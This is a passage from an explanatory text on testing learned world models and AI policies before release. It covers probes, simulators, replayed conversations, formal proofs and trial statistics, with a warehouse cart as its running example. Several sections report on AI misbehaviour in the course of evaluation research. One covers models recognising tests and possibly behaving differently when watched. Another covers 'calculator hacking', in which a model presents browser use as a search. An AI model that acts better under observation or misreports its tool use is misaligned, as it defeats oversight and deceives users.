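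The cart's probe could fail in the same way. If an update makes it read loads of 100, 300 and 500 kg as 170, 370 and 570 kg, it still ranks every pair correctly, but every reading is outside the tolerance. The engineer should measure the error in kilograms. Comparing the probe's readings with a few known weights would reveal the constant offset, which the engineer could correct by subtracting 70 kg from each reading.

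Larger changes need a larger correction. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, the probes' performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training. The researcher then fed the same inputs to the old and new versions of the model and calculated a map (a matrix plus a constant shift) from the new activity to the old. This restored the probes in all nine cases without any labels. In a separate test, Duan repaired all 111 stale probes with a similar method, although a repair counted as a success if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC.

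But realigning a probe only recovers whatever the network now represents. If the engineers retrained the cart on faulty loads, the probe would output those faulty loads. Realigning it also doesn't show that the later layers still use the load, so the engineers have to repeat the internal interventions on the new version.

### When separate models agree

Agreement among independently trained networks does not by itself prove that their shared representation is true. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version of the idea that such agreement reflects reality. It found that as image models and language models grow, they increasingly agree on which items are similar to each other, and proposed that they are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the idea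 to world models of a single environment and reports some convergence, within limits that depend on the architecture.

Later work has weakened the original evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with a network's width even when the representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score by chance. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the examples to remove any real correspondence and measured the similarity that remained. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure vanished, but models still agreed about which items are close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best score over many layers can itself make the convergence disappear, so it is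 still unclear whether overall structure converges.

Even the agreement about neighbours may reflect only broad similarities. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in an image model, using pictures, and in a language model, using their captions. The average overlap was 13.5 per cent with 1,024 items to choose from and 0.8 per cent with 15 million. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, but in a large one the image model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When both models used images, or both used text, their agreement held as the collection grew. Retrained copies of the cart's network are more like those pairs because they share sensors and records, so engineers should expect them to agree whether or not they are right.

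Agreement is evidence of truth only to the extent that the models would make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose two networks judge whether a cart is within its weight limit, and one wrongly passes 10 per cent of overloaded carts and the other 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both networks pass 0.5 per cent of overloaded carts. If the correlation is 0.5, both pass 3.8 per cent, and comparing the two networks exposes only about a quarter of the better one's errors.

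Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities in 15 language models. Reading the models' internal activity with probes lowered the rate of shared errors from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent of false claims, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were about as correlated as those in the models' written answers (0.28 against 0.25). Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but made little difference to the number of shared errors.

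More accurate models may not be better at catching each other's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different models on estimation questions had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme values. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation. Similar training text or the questions themselves could have caused it.

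Some shared errors are detectable without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims is wrong about the false one, so two models that each accept both must share an error. The test cannot detect the error of a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

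The cart's faulty training loads would cause a consistent error of this kind. Ten networks trained from different random starts would all put a full cart at 889 kg instead of 800, after every earlier trip and throughout every rollout. Training an eleventh on the same records would add almost nothing. It would be more useful to train one on loads from a platform scale, because that network would put the same cart at 800 kg, and the disagreement would give the engineers a reason to check the motor.

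## Testing against recorded outcomes and in simulators

A platform scale can reveal that the network represents the wrong load, but the claim about the cart also covers stops, whose outcomes are known only after a cart has braked. Before release, engineers can get evidence about stops from records of other people's driving or from a simulator. The records contain real outcomes, but mostly for actions the new policy would not choose. A simulator lets the policy choose its own actions, but computes the outcomes from rules that someone assumed or a network learned.

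### Replaying the drivers' records

To *replay* a recorded trip, an engineer feeds the network the sensor readings and commands up to the moment the driver brakes. The engineer then gives the world model the driver's remaining commands and compares its predicted stopping point with the real one. This tests the world model even if the policy would have braked differently, because the world model takes the commands as input.

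Replay reveals much less about the policy. Suppose the policy would have braked half a second later than the driver did. At 1.5 metres per second, the cart would have travelled another 75 cm before braking, but the recorded readings come from a cart that was already slowing down. After the driver brakes, the recording no longer shows what the policy would have observed or where the cart would have stopped.

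*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how one policy would perform from records of another. The most direct method keeps every recorded outcome but gives more weight to actions that the new policy takes more often than the drivers did:

estimated overshoot rate = (1/n) Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if recorded approach i overshot the line and 0 if it didn't. The weight wᵢ is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action in that situation, divided by the drivers' probability. The estimate is right on average if the engineers know the drivers' probabilities and the records meet the two earlier conditions on coverage and unrecorded influences.

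### What twenty hard stops can show

An estimate that is right on average can still be very unreliable. Suppose the records contain 10,000 approaches to the end of an aisle, and the drivers braked hard on 20 of them, or 0.2 per cent. If the new policy would brake hard half the time, each recorded hard stop has a weight of 0.5 / 0.002 = 250, and each gentle stop has a weight of about 0.5.

A single overshoot among the 20 hard stops adds 250 / 10,000, or 2.5 percentage points, to the estimated overshoot rate for all approaches. If hard stops overshoot 5 per cent of the time, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the 20 did, in which case the estimate would show no problem with hard braking. A standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 80 for the 10,000 approaches, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 80 approaches made by the new policy itself.

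Longer sequences make this worse because the weights multiply. If the policy makes two such choices in a row and the drivers' choices were independent, a trip with two hard stops has a weight of 62,500. Only about four trips in a million are like this. If the drivers never braked hard there, the records contain no examples to reweight.

The cart's claim requires its tolerances to hold in at least 999 of every 1,000 stretches. To show this for hard stops with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need to record about 3,000 hard stops without a failure. At the rate drivers make hard stops, that would take 1.5 million recorded approaches. A remotely driven cart that made one hard stop a minute could make enough in 50 hours.

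Engineers can also fit a model of the environment to the records and run the new policy inside it. This avoids the huge weights but still requires coverage. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a bound on the resulting error with two terms, one for the learned model's bias and one for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data.

### World models written as programs

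Some world models are programs that engineers can read and run against the records step by step. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes a system that can write such programs while it plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must discover. A language model writes Python code that sets up each level, updates its state after every move, draws the resulting screen and checks whether the level is over. To test the code, the system replays the recorded moves through it and compares the predicted screens with the real ones.

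A program that matches every recorded outcome can still be wrong about a move that nobody has made. In level 8 of one game, the program had matched all the earlier evidence. It predicted that the player could safely enter a patrol's square because the patrol would move away. The move was safe, but the patrol exploded instead, because the player touched it from the side. No earlier move had produced that kind of contact, so no replay could have exposed the mistake. After a correction, the program reproduced all 168 screen changes in the test, and a search through its predictions found a 12-move route that completed the level.

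The same game also shows how several programs can fit a record exactly. The player has a limited number of moves, but the screen shows only a bar of 64 cells that shrinks as the player uses up moves. After one move, 63 cells are lit, so the limit could be anywhere from 43 to 127 moves. After the second move, 61 are lit, which narrows the range to between 43 and 51. The true limit is 50. A program that assumes 45 would match the record so far but wrongly predict that the game ends after the 45th move.

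A program can also predict every movement correctly without containing the right goal. In another game, Tycho's program reproduced the observed moves exactly, but no level had ended yet, so the record didn't show what ends a level. Tycho guessed one goal after another, planned moves to reach each, and used 314 moves without completing a level.

Lehmann and colleagues also compared versions of Tycho that used the language model Claude Opus 4.8. A version that repaired its program automatically after a mismatch correctly predicted 88 per cent of the screen changes tested, while a version that repaired it only on request predicted 16 per cent. But the more accurate version scored 83 out of 100 in play, and the other scored 88. This difference may not mean much, because they ran each version only once and every version averages at least 98.68 with four newer models. The comparison still shows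 that a large gain in predictive accuracy need not improve play.

A mismatch between the program's predictions and the record is much more informative than a match, because it proves that something in the program is wrong. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested four versions of a game-playing agent under four combinations of language model and reasoning effort. The version that had to reproduce the record exactly scored highest each time, sometimes narrowly, and used far more computing resources. It also received ready-made templates, so the replay check may not be the only reason for its higher scores.

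Programs can be more accurate over many steps than networks that predict one step at a time. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs from stated rules for three small simulated worlds. The programs were exact in all 24 rollouts of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each step directly was exact in none of its 24.

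Schwoebel and colleagues call these programs "verified", meaning that the code runs and never breaks certain declared conditions, such as a stock level staying above zero. When a weak language model wrote the programs, every one passed this check, although none handled every case correctly. The cart's stopping formula is a short program of this kind. It would pass a check that stopping distances are positive and increase with load, and it would make no rounding errors that grow over a rollout, but it would still be wrong whenever hot brakes supply less than 900 newtons.

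### Replaying conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI used replay to predict how often a new language model would misbehave. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After release, the researchers applied the same check to real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases.

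According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least that factor, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right in 7 of 13.

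Replay had more difficulty beating a much simpler forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer to the true rate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average, although it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Williams and colleagues fixed these predictions before looking at the real rates, but the method included an update made after the model's release.

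The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining error had to come from differences between the replay system and the real service. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

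Replay suits this problem because the new model writes its own reply, and a grader can often recognise misbehaviour in the reply without knowing what the user did next. An engineer can't judge a braking command that way, since its safety depends on where the cart stops. The replayed conversations come from users of the older model, and a more capable model may attract different requests. OpenAI also does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

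When a model uses tools, as with the cart, each action changes what it observes next. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and a database of earlier responses. A third model compared real and simulated runs and identified the simulated run as the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance. Without the extra material, this happened only 11.6 per cent of the time. But a realistic response can still be wrong. For example, a simulated tool might report that a file exists when it doesn't, which could change what the model does afterwards.

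### How a simulator's errors accumulate

Suppose a simulator assigns 1 per cent of the probability to the wrong outcomes at every step, and a policy earns between 0 and 1 point per step for 50 steps. The simulated and real runs start in the same state. After one step, their probabilities can differ by 1 percentage point, after two steps by 2, and so on, up to 49 points when the policy earns its last reward. Adding these up gives the largest possible error in the total:

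0.01 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 12.25 points

A simulator that is 99 per cent right at each step might misjudge the policy's total by almost a quarter of the 50-point maximum. This is a simple case of the *simulation lemma*, which limits the gap between a policy's value in a model and its value in the real environment. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples this limit, to 49.5 points out of a possible 100.

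*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual calculation counts some errors more than once. Probability already in the wrong place cannot be misplaced again, so at least 99 per cent of the remaining agreement between the model and the real system is kept at each step. The difference between them is therefore at most 1 − 0.99ᵗ after t steps, and the total error over 50 steps is at most about 10.5 points.

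An example adapted from theirs shows that an error this large can occur. A real cart earns one point per step but has a 1 per cent chance at each step of a fault that ends its earnings. The simulator leaves out the fault, so it predicts 50 points, while the real cart earns an average of 39.5.

The cart's two-second forecast takes 20 steps. With a 1 per cent error at each step, up to 18 per cent of forecasts could be wrong, while the claimed limit is 0.1 per cent. This argument alone can guarantee that limit only if the error per step is no more than about one in 20,000. Real errors often have smaller effects than the worst case, and during a real drive the laser scanner would keep correcting the cart's position.

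*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the theory requires one-step errors to be small in the situations that the evaluated policy reaches. For the cart, these include hard stops that the drivers' records barely cover.

### Learned simulators make tasks look easier

Robotics researchers increasingly use learned world models as simulators. These models take a camera image and a robot's commands and generate the images that would follow. In a *closed-loop* test, the robot's control policy responds to each generated image with its next command.

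Some results are encouraging. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real performance for four kinds of policy on four tasks, though the starting positions were like those in the simulator's training data. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the predicted and real success rates of six policies had a correlation of 0.983. But that simulator received each policy's complete sequence of commands in advance, so the test didn't show how the policies would react to the simulator's mistakes.

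A high correlation between simulated and real success rates helps engineers choose between policies, but it isn't enough to decide whether to release one. If three policies succeed 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the time in reality and 70, 80 and 90 per cent in the simulator, the correlation is perfect but every estimate is too high.

Learned simulators tend to overestimate how well policies perform on real robots. Policies scored slightly higher in the interactive simulator than on real robots, and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both of its world models made tasks too easy. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces part of the problem to generated videos in which the robot completes a task after a failed grasp. The line it fitted for an existing simulator implies that a policy that always failed would appear to succeed about 9 per cent of the time in that simulator. The paper's own method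 reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

A simulator can even rank policies in the wrong order. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested simulators that generate images in several rounds of refinement. With only two rounds, some ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots.

A simulator can also predict the right number of failures but get their causes wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared closed-loop runs in seven learned simulators with runs in conventional simulators and on a humanoid robot. In one example, a robot tries to put a cloth in a basket and drops it, but in the learned simulator it tries to grasp the basket instead. Both runs count as failures, but an engineer who saw only the learned simulator's run would try to fix the robot's choice of target when the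 fault was its grip. On a set of two-armed tasks, the predicted rates of planning and execution failures were wrong by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the simulator.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy start to fail, such as moving the basket. They chose pairs of similar scenes in which the success rate dropped, then measured the drop in the learned simulators. The simulators understated the drop in 95.2 per cent of cases on the two-armed tasks. The choice of pairs could explain some of this, because a simulator that showed the same drop only after the basket was moved slightly further would also count as understating it. But such a simulator would still mislead someone deciding where the robot can safely work.

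The cart's engineers should expect the same problem from a simulator trained on the drivers' records. Because it learned from thousands of gentle stops, it might show a full cart stopping at the line even when the policy brakes too late. Before using the simulator to judge the policy, the engineers should check whether it reproduces known failures, such as measured overshoots with a full cart.

### Checking each plan before carrying it out

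A robot can also use a world model to reject bad plans before it acts. In *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026), a language model that can interpret images proposes three plans for moving coloured blocks. A world model predicts each result, and a separate network called a *critic* scores whether the predicted steps are consistent and reach the goal. The robot carries out the best plan that passes. If no plan passes after two further rounds of proposals, it carries out one of the rejected plans.

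Eze and Crick tested the system on a small robot arm with six tasks and ten attempts at each. They compared it with the planner alone and with a version that used a weaker world model:

| | Planner alone | Weaker world model | Verify2Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 53.3% | 61.7% | 83.3% |
| Executed plans that were correct | 93.3% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Correct plan ranked first, using simulated copies of 42 real scenes | — | 71.4% | 97.6% |
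| Correct plan ranked first, using the camera images | — | 23.8% | 71.4% |

Verify2Act succeeded in 83.3 per cent of attempts and completed 18 more tasks than the planner alone. Rejecting bad plans can explain at most four of those 18, because the planner alone already produced a correct plan in 56 of 60 attempts. The gain came mainly from the robot gripping or placing blocks badly less often, even though every version used the same gripping and placing skills. Verify2Act may have chosen plans that were easier to carry out, or the difference may be due to chance.

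With the weaker world model, plans that passed the check succeeded 59 per cent of the time, while plans that failed it but were carried out anyway succeeded 67 per cent of the time. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance, but the results give no evidence that passing made success more likely.

Plans that pass a better world model's check aren't always more likely to succeed. In a simulated nut-assembly task, 62 per cent of the plans that passed Verify2Act's check succeeded, compared with 76 per cent of those that passed the weaker world model's check. Verify2Act still completed more tasks overall.

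Engineers who add such a check to the cart therefore need to compare the success rates of accepted and rejected plans, and to record whether each failure came from the plan or its execution. The check also needs information that the policy doesn't rely on. If both use a load entry stuck at 300 kg, the check will approve a plan to begin full braking 70 cm before the line even when the cart is full and needs a metre to stop.

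### Internal measures and a real robot

If measurements inside a network predicted its performance, engineers could use them to choose a network before any trial. *INTACT* (Sun, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model together with a component that turns a desired change in the latent state into an action. The researchers compared four measurements with performance across 15 saved versions of the network, one from each of five passes through the data in three training runs. Three measured how closely the network's actions matched an expert's, and the fourth measured how evenly its latent states spread across the available dimensions. All four had correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 with success on four simulated tasks.

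But average success rose from 38 per cent after the first pass to 90 per cent after the third, then barely changed, reaching 91 per cent after the fifth. Almost any quantity that improves with training would correlate with success over that range. It is harder to show that a measure can distinguish good finished networks from bad ones, which is what an engineer choosing between them needs.

Sun and colleagues also trained INTACT in simulation to find and press a bell, then ran it on a real robot with no further training. It succeeded in 24 of 40 trials, or 60 per cent (confidence interval roughly 45 to 74 per cent). An earlier world model, LeWM, nearly always failed. Pressing the bell was not one of the four simulated tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the internal measures would have predicted the result.

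LeWM's published success rate on those four simulated tasks was about 86 per cent, which gave little indication that it would fail on the robot. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure partly to LeWM carrying out several steps without taking a new image, so that its errors accumulated. INTACT took a new image after each short group of actions and could correct its errors, so some of INTACT's success came from feedback available only once the robot was moving.

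### Proofs about an assumed world

*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to cover cases that are too numerous to test one by one. A verifier takes a model of the environment, a policy and an exact requirement, and tries to prove that the policy meets the requirement in every case the model allows.

Suppose the cart's scanner always detects a person standing 1.2 metres ahead, and the cart begins full braking within a tenth of a second. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels up to 0.15 metres before it brakes and up to 1 metre while braking. The total is at most 1.15 metres, so the cart always stops in time. The proof covers every load up to 600 kg and every speed up to 1.5 metres per second.

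The proof also assumes that the brakes supply 900 newtons. If hot brakes supply only 700, a full cart travels 1.29 metres while braking and 1.44 metres in all. The proof is still correct, but its conclusion doesn't apply to this cart, which would hit the person.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse delivery robot that has learned mostly in the main corridor and finds a promising shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never observed the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes that agents keep estimating how reliable each part of their world model is, so that a verifier can refuse to certify a route when the agent has too little data about it. The paper is a research agenda, and the reliability estimates would themselves need testing.

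Small errors in a learned model can also weaken a proof considerably. If the model assigns 1 per cent of the probability to the wrong outcomes at each step, a collision that is impossible in the model over 50 steps could still have a nearly 40 per cent chance of happening in reality. Engineers need a limit on the model's error before they can apply a proof about the model to the cart.

The best-known proposal to use such proofs for advanced AI is *guaranteed safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in 2024. It combines a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can check. Supporters argue that people could examine the world model and the specification even without understanding the AI system. Critics such as Andrew Dickson reply that a proof about symbols is not a guarantee about the physical world,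 and that nobody can model the most serious dangers in enough detail.

The proof cannot validate its own assumptions, as the critics say, but it can make them easier to test. The cart's engineers could repeat the proof for every braking force from 700 to 900 newtons, find that the scanner must detect people at 1.44 metres, and then measure the force of hot brakes with a gauge. This works because the physics is simple. Predicting how people will move around the cart is much harder, and a proof based on the assumption that they stand still does not cover someone who steps into the cart's path. For an AI system that could affect a whole economy, far more of the necessary assumptions would concern behaviour that is hard to predict.

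### Models that recognise a test

A good test result is useful only if the model would behave the same way after release. A language model may recognise that it is being tested, and its picture of the situation then includes something that won't be true in real use. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, describe models that recognise some tests. In those reports, tools that read the models' internal activity suggest that they sometimes recognise a test without saying so. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will be too favourable. It might also behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

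Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests were. They showed complete records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified at least 98.9 per cent of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests. It also classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py", seemed to make the tests recognisable.

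A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 26.8 per cent of runs on tests designed to tempt a model into scheming, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations and 0.007 per cent of replayed ones. This measure misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

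Replay therefore seems to avoid many of the clues in artificial tests. But in the comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A new model would be continuing an older model's conversations, and it might detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

The cart's network could respond differently to tests without representing what a test is. Simulated scanner readings might lack the dust and flicker of real ones, and a network trained on both could learn to tell them apart and calculate stopping distances differently for each. It could then pass every test in the simulator and still fail in the warehouse. An engineer can check for this by training a probe on the latent state to distinguish simulated readings from real ones, then changing the signal the probe detects during a simulated approach while keeping the position, speed and load the same. If the predicted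 stopping distance changes, the engineer cannot assume that good results in the simulator apply to the real cart.

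## Running limited trials and deciding on release

Simulators leave open how the real cart responds to its policy's own commands, and engineers can only find out by letting it drive. They can widen its authority in stages, so that each stage risks little and supplies evidence for the next:

| Stage | What the network controls | What the stage can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent operation | Nothing. A person drives while the system logs the network's estimates and forecasts | Whether position, heading and load match reality on live sensor data, and whether forecasts hold for the driver's commands | The results of the policy's own commands |
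| Confined trials | One cart in an empty hall, with a remote stop | Whether forecasts hold for commands that drivers rarely gave, and whether the policy copes with the situations it creates | How people react, and conditions that the hall lacks |
| Limited use | A few slow carts in part of the warehouse | Whether the representation stays accurate through real shifts and changes of stock | Rare failures, and the effects of a large fleet |
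| Wider use | The whole fleet | Rare failures, and how the carts change their surroundings | Conditions that have not yet occurred |

All four stages test the network from outside, so engineers still need to intervene on its internals to show that its forecasts depend on the load represented in its latent state.

California requires a similar sequence for self-driving vehicles. Under the rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe.

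### Silent operation

Hospitals already test medical AI this way. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that examined ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which ones would need surgery for a blockage. On held-out images from the original data, its AUC was 0.90. The researchers then ran it for five months on new patients, whose doctors treated them as usual without seeing its predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold the network flagged every kidney as blocked.

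The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had more blockages on the right side. Giving the network each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was the file format, which had changed from JPEG to PNG. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. Because the researchers had found this fix using the trial's data, they retrained the network and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where it scored about 0.91.

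No test on the stored images could have revealed the fault, because they all had the old format. The cart might have a similar fault if its live scanner readings arrive a tenth of a second later than in the recordings.

Silent operation also needs correct answers to compare the model's outputs with. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking outputs on site against the correct answers. For the cart, a scale in the floor of each packing station would measure the true load without slowing anyone down.

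The main limitation of these trials is that nobody acts on the model's predictions. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on a system for running them in hospitals, notes that the final test of a medical model is the effect of using it, which developers have to measure separately. The cart's log, like a replayed recording, doesn't show where the policy's own commands would have led.

### Closer to the driver, worse at driving

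Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, found that retraining a driving policy can bring its plans closer to human drivers' choices and still make it drive worse. They took PlanTF, a planning network for self-driving cars, and retrained it on further driving records in 12 runs that differed in method, order or random start. They measured how far each updated planner's path lay from the human driver's and how well it drove in a simulator. Six of the 12 planned paths closer to the human drivers' than the original had, but all 12 drove worse.

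In one run, the average distance from the driver's path fell from 3.56 to 3.03 metres, while the driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. The lower score in that run could be due to chance, since the test had only 56 relevant scenarios, but chance is a less likely explanation for a drop in all 12 runs. The driving was simulated, so the study doesn't show how the planners would perform on a road.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains why the two scores can disagree. Once a policy departs slightly from the recorded path, it may be in a situation the records don't contain, and its next error can be larger.

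Scores on recorded data are still somewhat informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight planners and found that an overall score on recorded data ranked them much as simulated driving did (rank correlation 0.90). The correlation was only 0.45 for the collision part of the score. Very cautious planners ranked high on recorded data but lost points in simulation for being slow or running out of time. Engineers can therefore use silent operation to reject a cart, but they need confined trials before they accept one.

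### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the true failure rate were 1 per cent or higher, a run of 300 successes would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that this differs from a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 1 per cent, which would also depend on what the engineers believed before the test.

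For other numbers of trials, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large:

| Trials, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that practical constraints often limit tests of robot arms to 10 to 60 trials. Showing that the cart fails at most one time in 1,000 takes about 9,000 trials without a failure, with empty, half-full and full carts tested separately.

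A good cart can fail this kind of test. A cart with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent again takes 473 trials in total with no second failure.

Engineers should decide the number of trials beforehand and report every attempt, because making a small adjustment after each failure and restarting the count can produce a clean run by chance. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent and the adjustments do nothing, ten attempts give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one run of 300 trials without a failure.

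Measuring the rate of rare disasters takes far more driving than anyone can do before release. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without causing a death before developers could say with 95 per cent confidence that they kill less often than human drivers. That is 5,500 times the minimum mileage California sets for one testing phase of a light vehicle. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) concludes that confidence in very low failure rates has to come partly from evidence other than test driving. It describes *confidence bootstrapping*, in which developers start with little exposure and expand it as safe operation accumulates.

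### Trials that fail together

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the model and conditions stay the same, but both assumptions are easy to break. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that robot trials may be linked by a shared setup, a shared operator or continuous running. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) recommends treating a whole run as the statistical unit, or accounting for the links between jobs, because each of its simulated factory jobs starts from whatever the previous job left behind.

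Suppose the cart makes 300 stops over ten shifts, and whatever causes failures, such as a damp floor, affects a whole shift. In the extreme case, all 30 stops in a shift succeed or fail together. The engineers then effectively have ten trials instead of 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Ten more shifts would help much more than 300 more stops on the same day. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that evidence about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested rather than the number of attempts.

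More clean trials can lower an assessor's confidence. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs, including some doubt that the trials were independent. As clean trials accumulated, this confidence rose and then fell towards zero. A long clean run can come from a reliable system or from trials that stayed in easy conditions. Engineers can reduce this doubt by deliberately varying the trial conditions and recording them for every trial.

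Salako and Muhammad also studied how many further successes are needed to regain confidence after one failure. Their example is a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. In one calculation, an assessor who considered which kind of failure had occurred needed about 1,000 times as many successes as one who treated all failures alike. Under weaker starting assumptions, no number of successes was enough. The cart's log should therefore record what went wrong as well as the number of failures.

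### Informative actions and safe ones

Trials have to vary the commands to reveal their effects, but the most informative commands are often the most dangerous. Driving slowly is the obvious precaution, but it can hide the fault the trial is meant to find.

If a full cart's load entry sticks at 300 kg, the network forecasts that a full-force stop from 0.5 metres per second will take 69 mm, but the cart takes 111 mm. The 42 mm error is well within the 100 mm tolerance. The error exceeds that tolerance only above about 0.77 metres per second, so the cart could make deliveries at 0.5 metres per second for months without recording a failure. At 1.5 metres per second, the same fault makes the cart stop 375 mm too far.

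Engineers can ease the conflict by measuring the size of each error instead of only recording whether the cart passed. The cart's real stopping distance is 1.6 times the forecast at any speed, so they can find this error with a tape measure on the first slow trial. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a comparison of robot policies that needed 80 trials to establish a difference with pass-or-fail scoring, but only 18 with a continuous score. Slow trials can still miss some problems, such as those that appear only when the brakes get hot.

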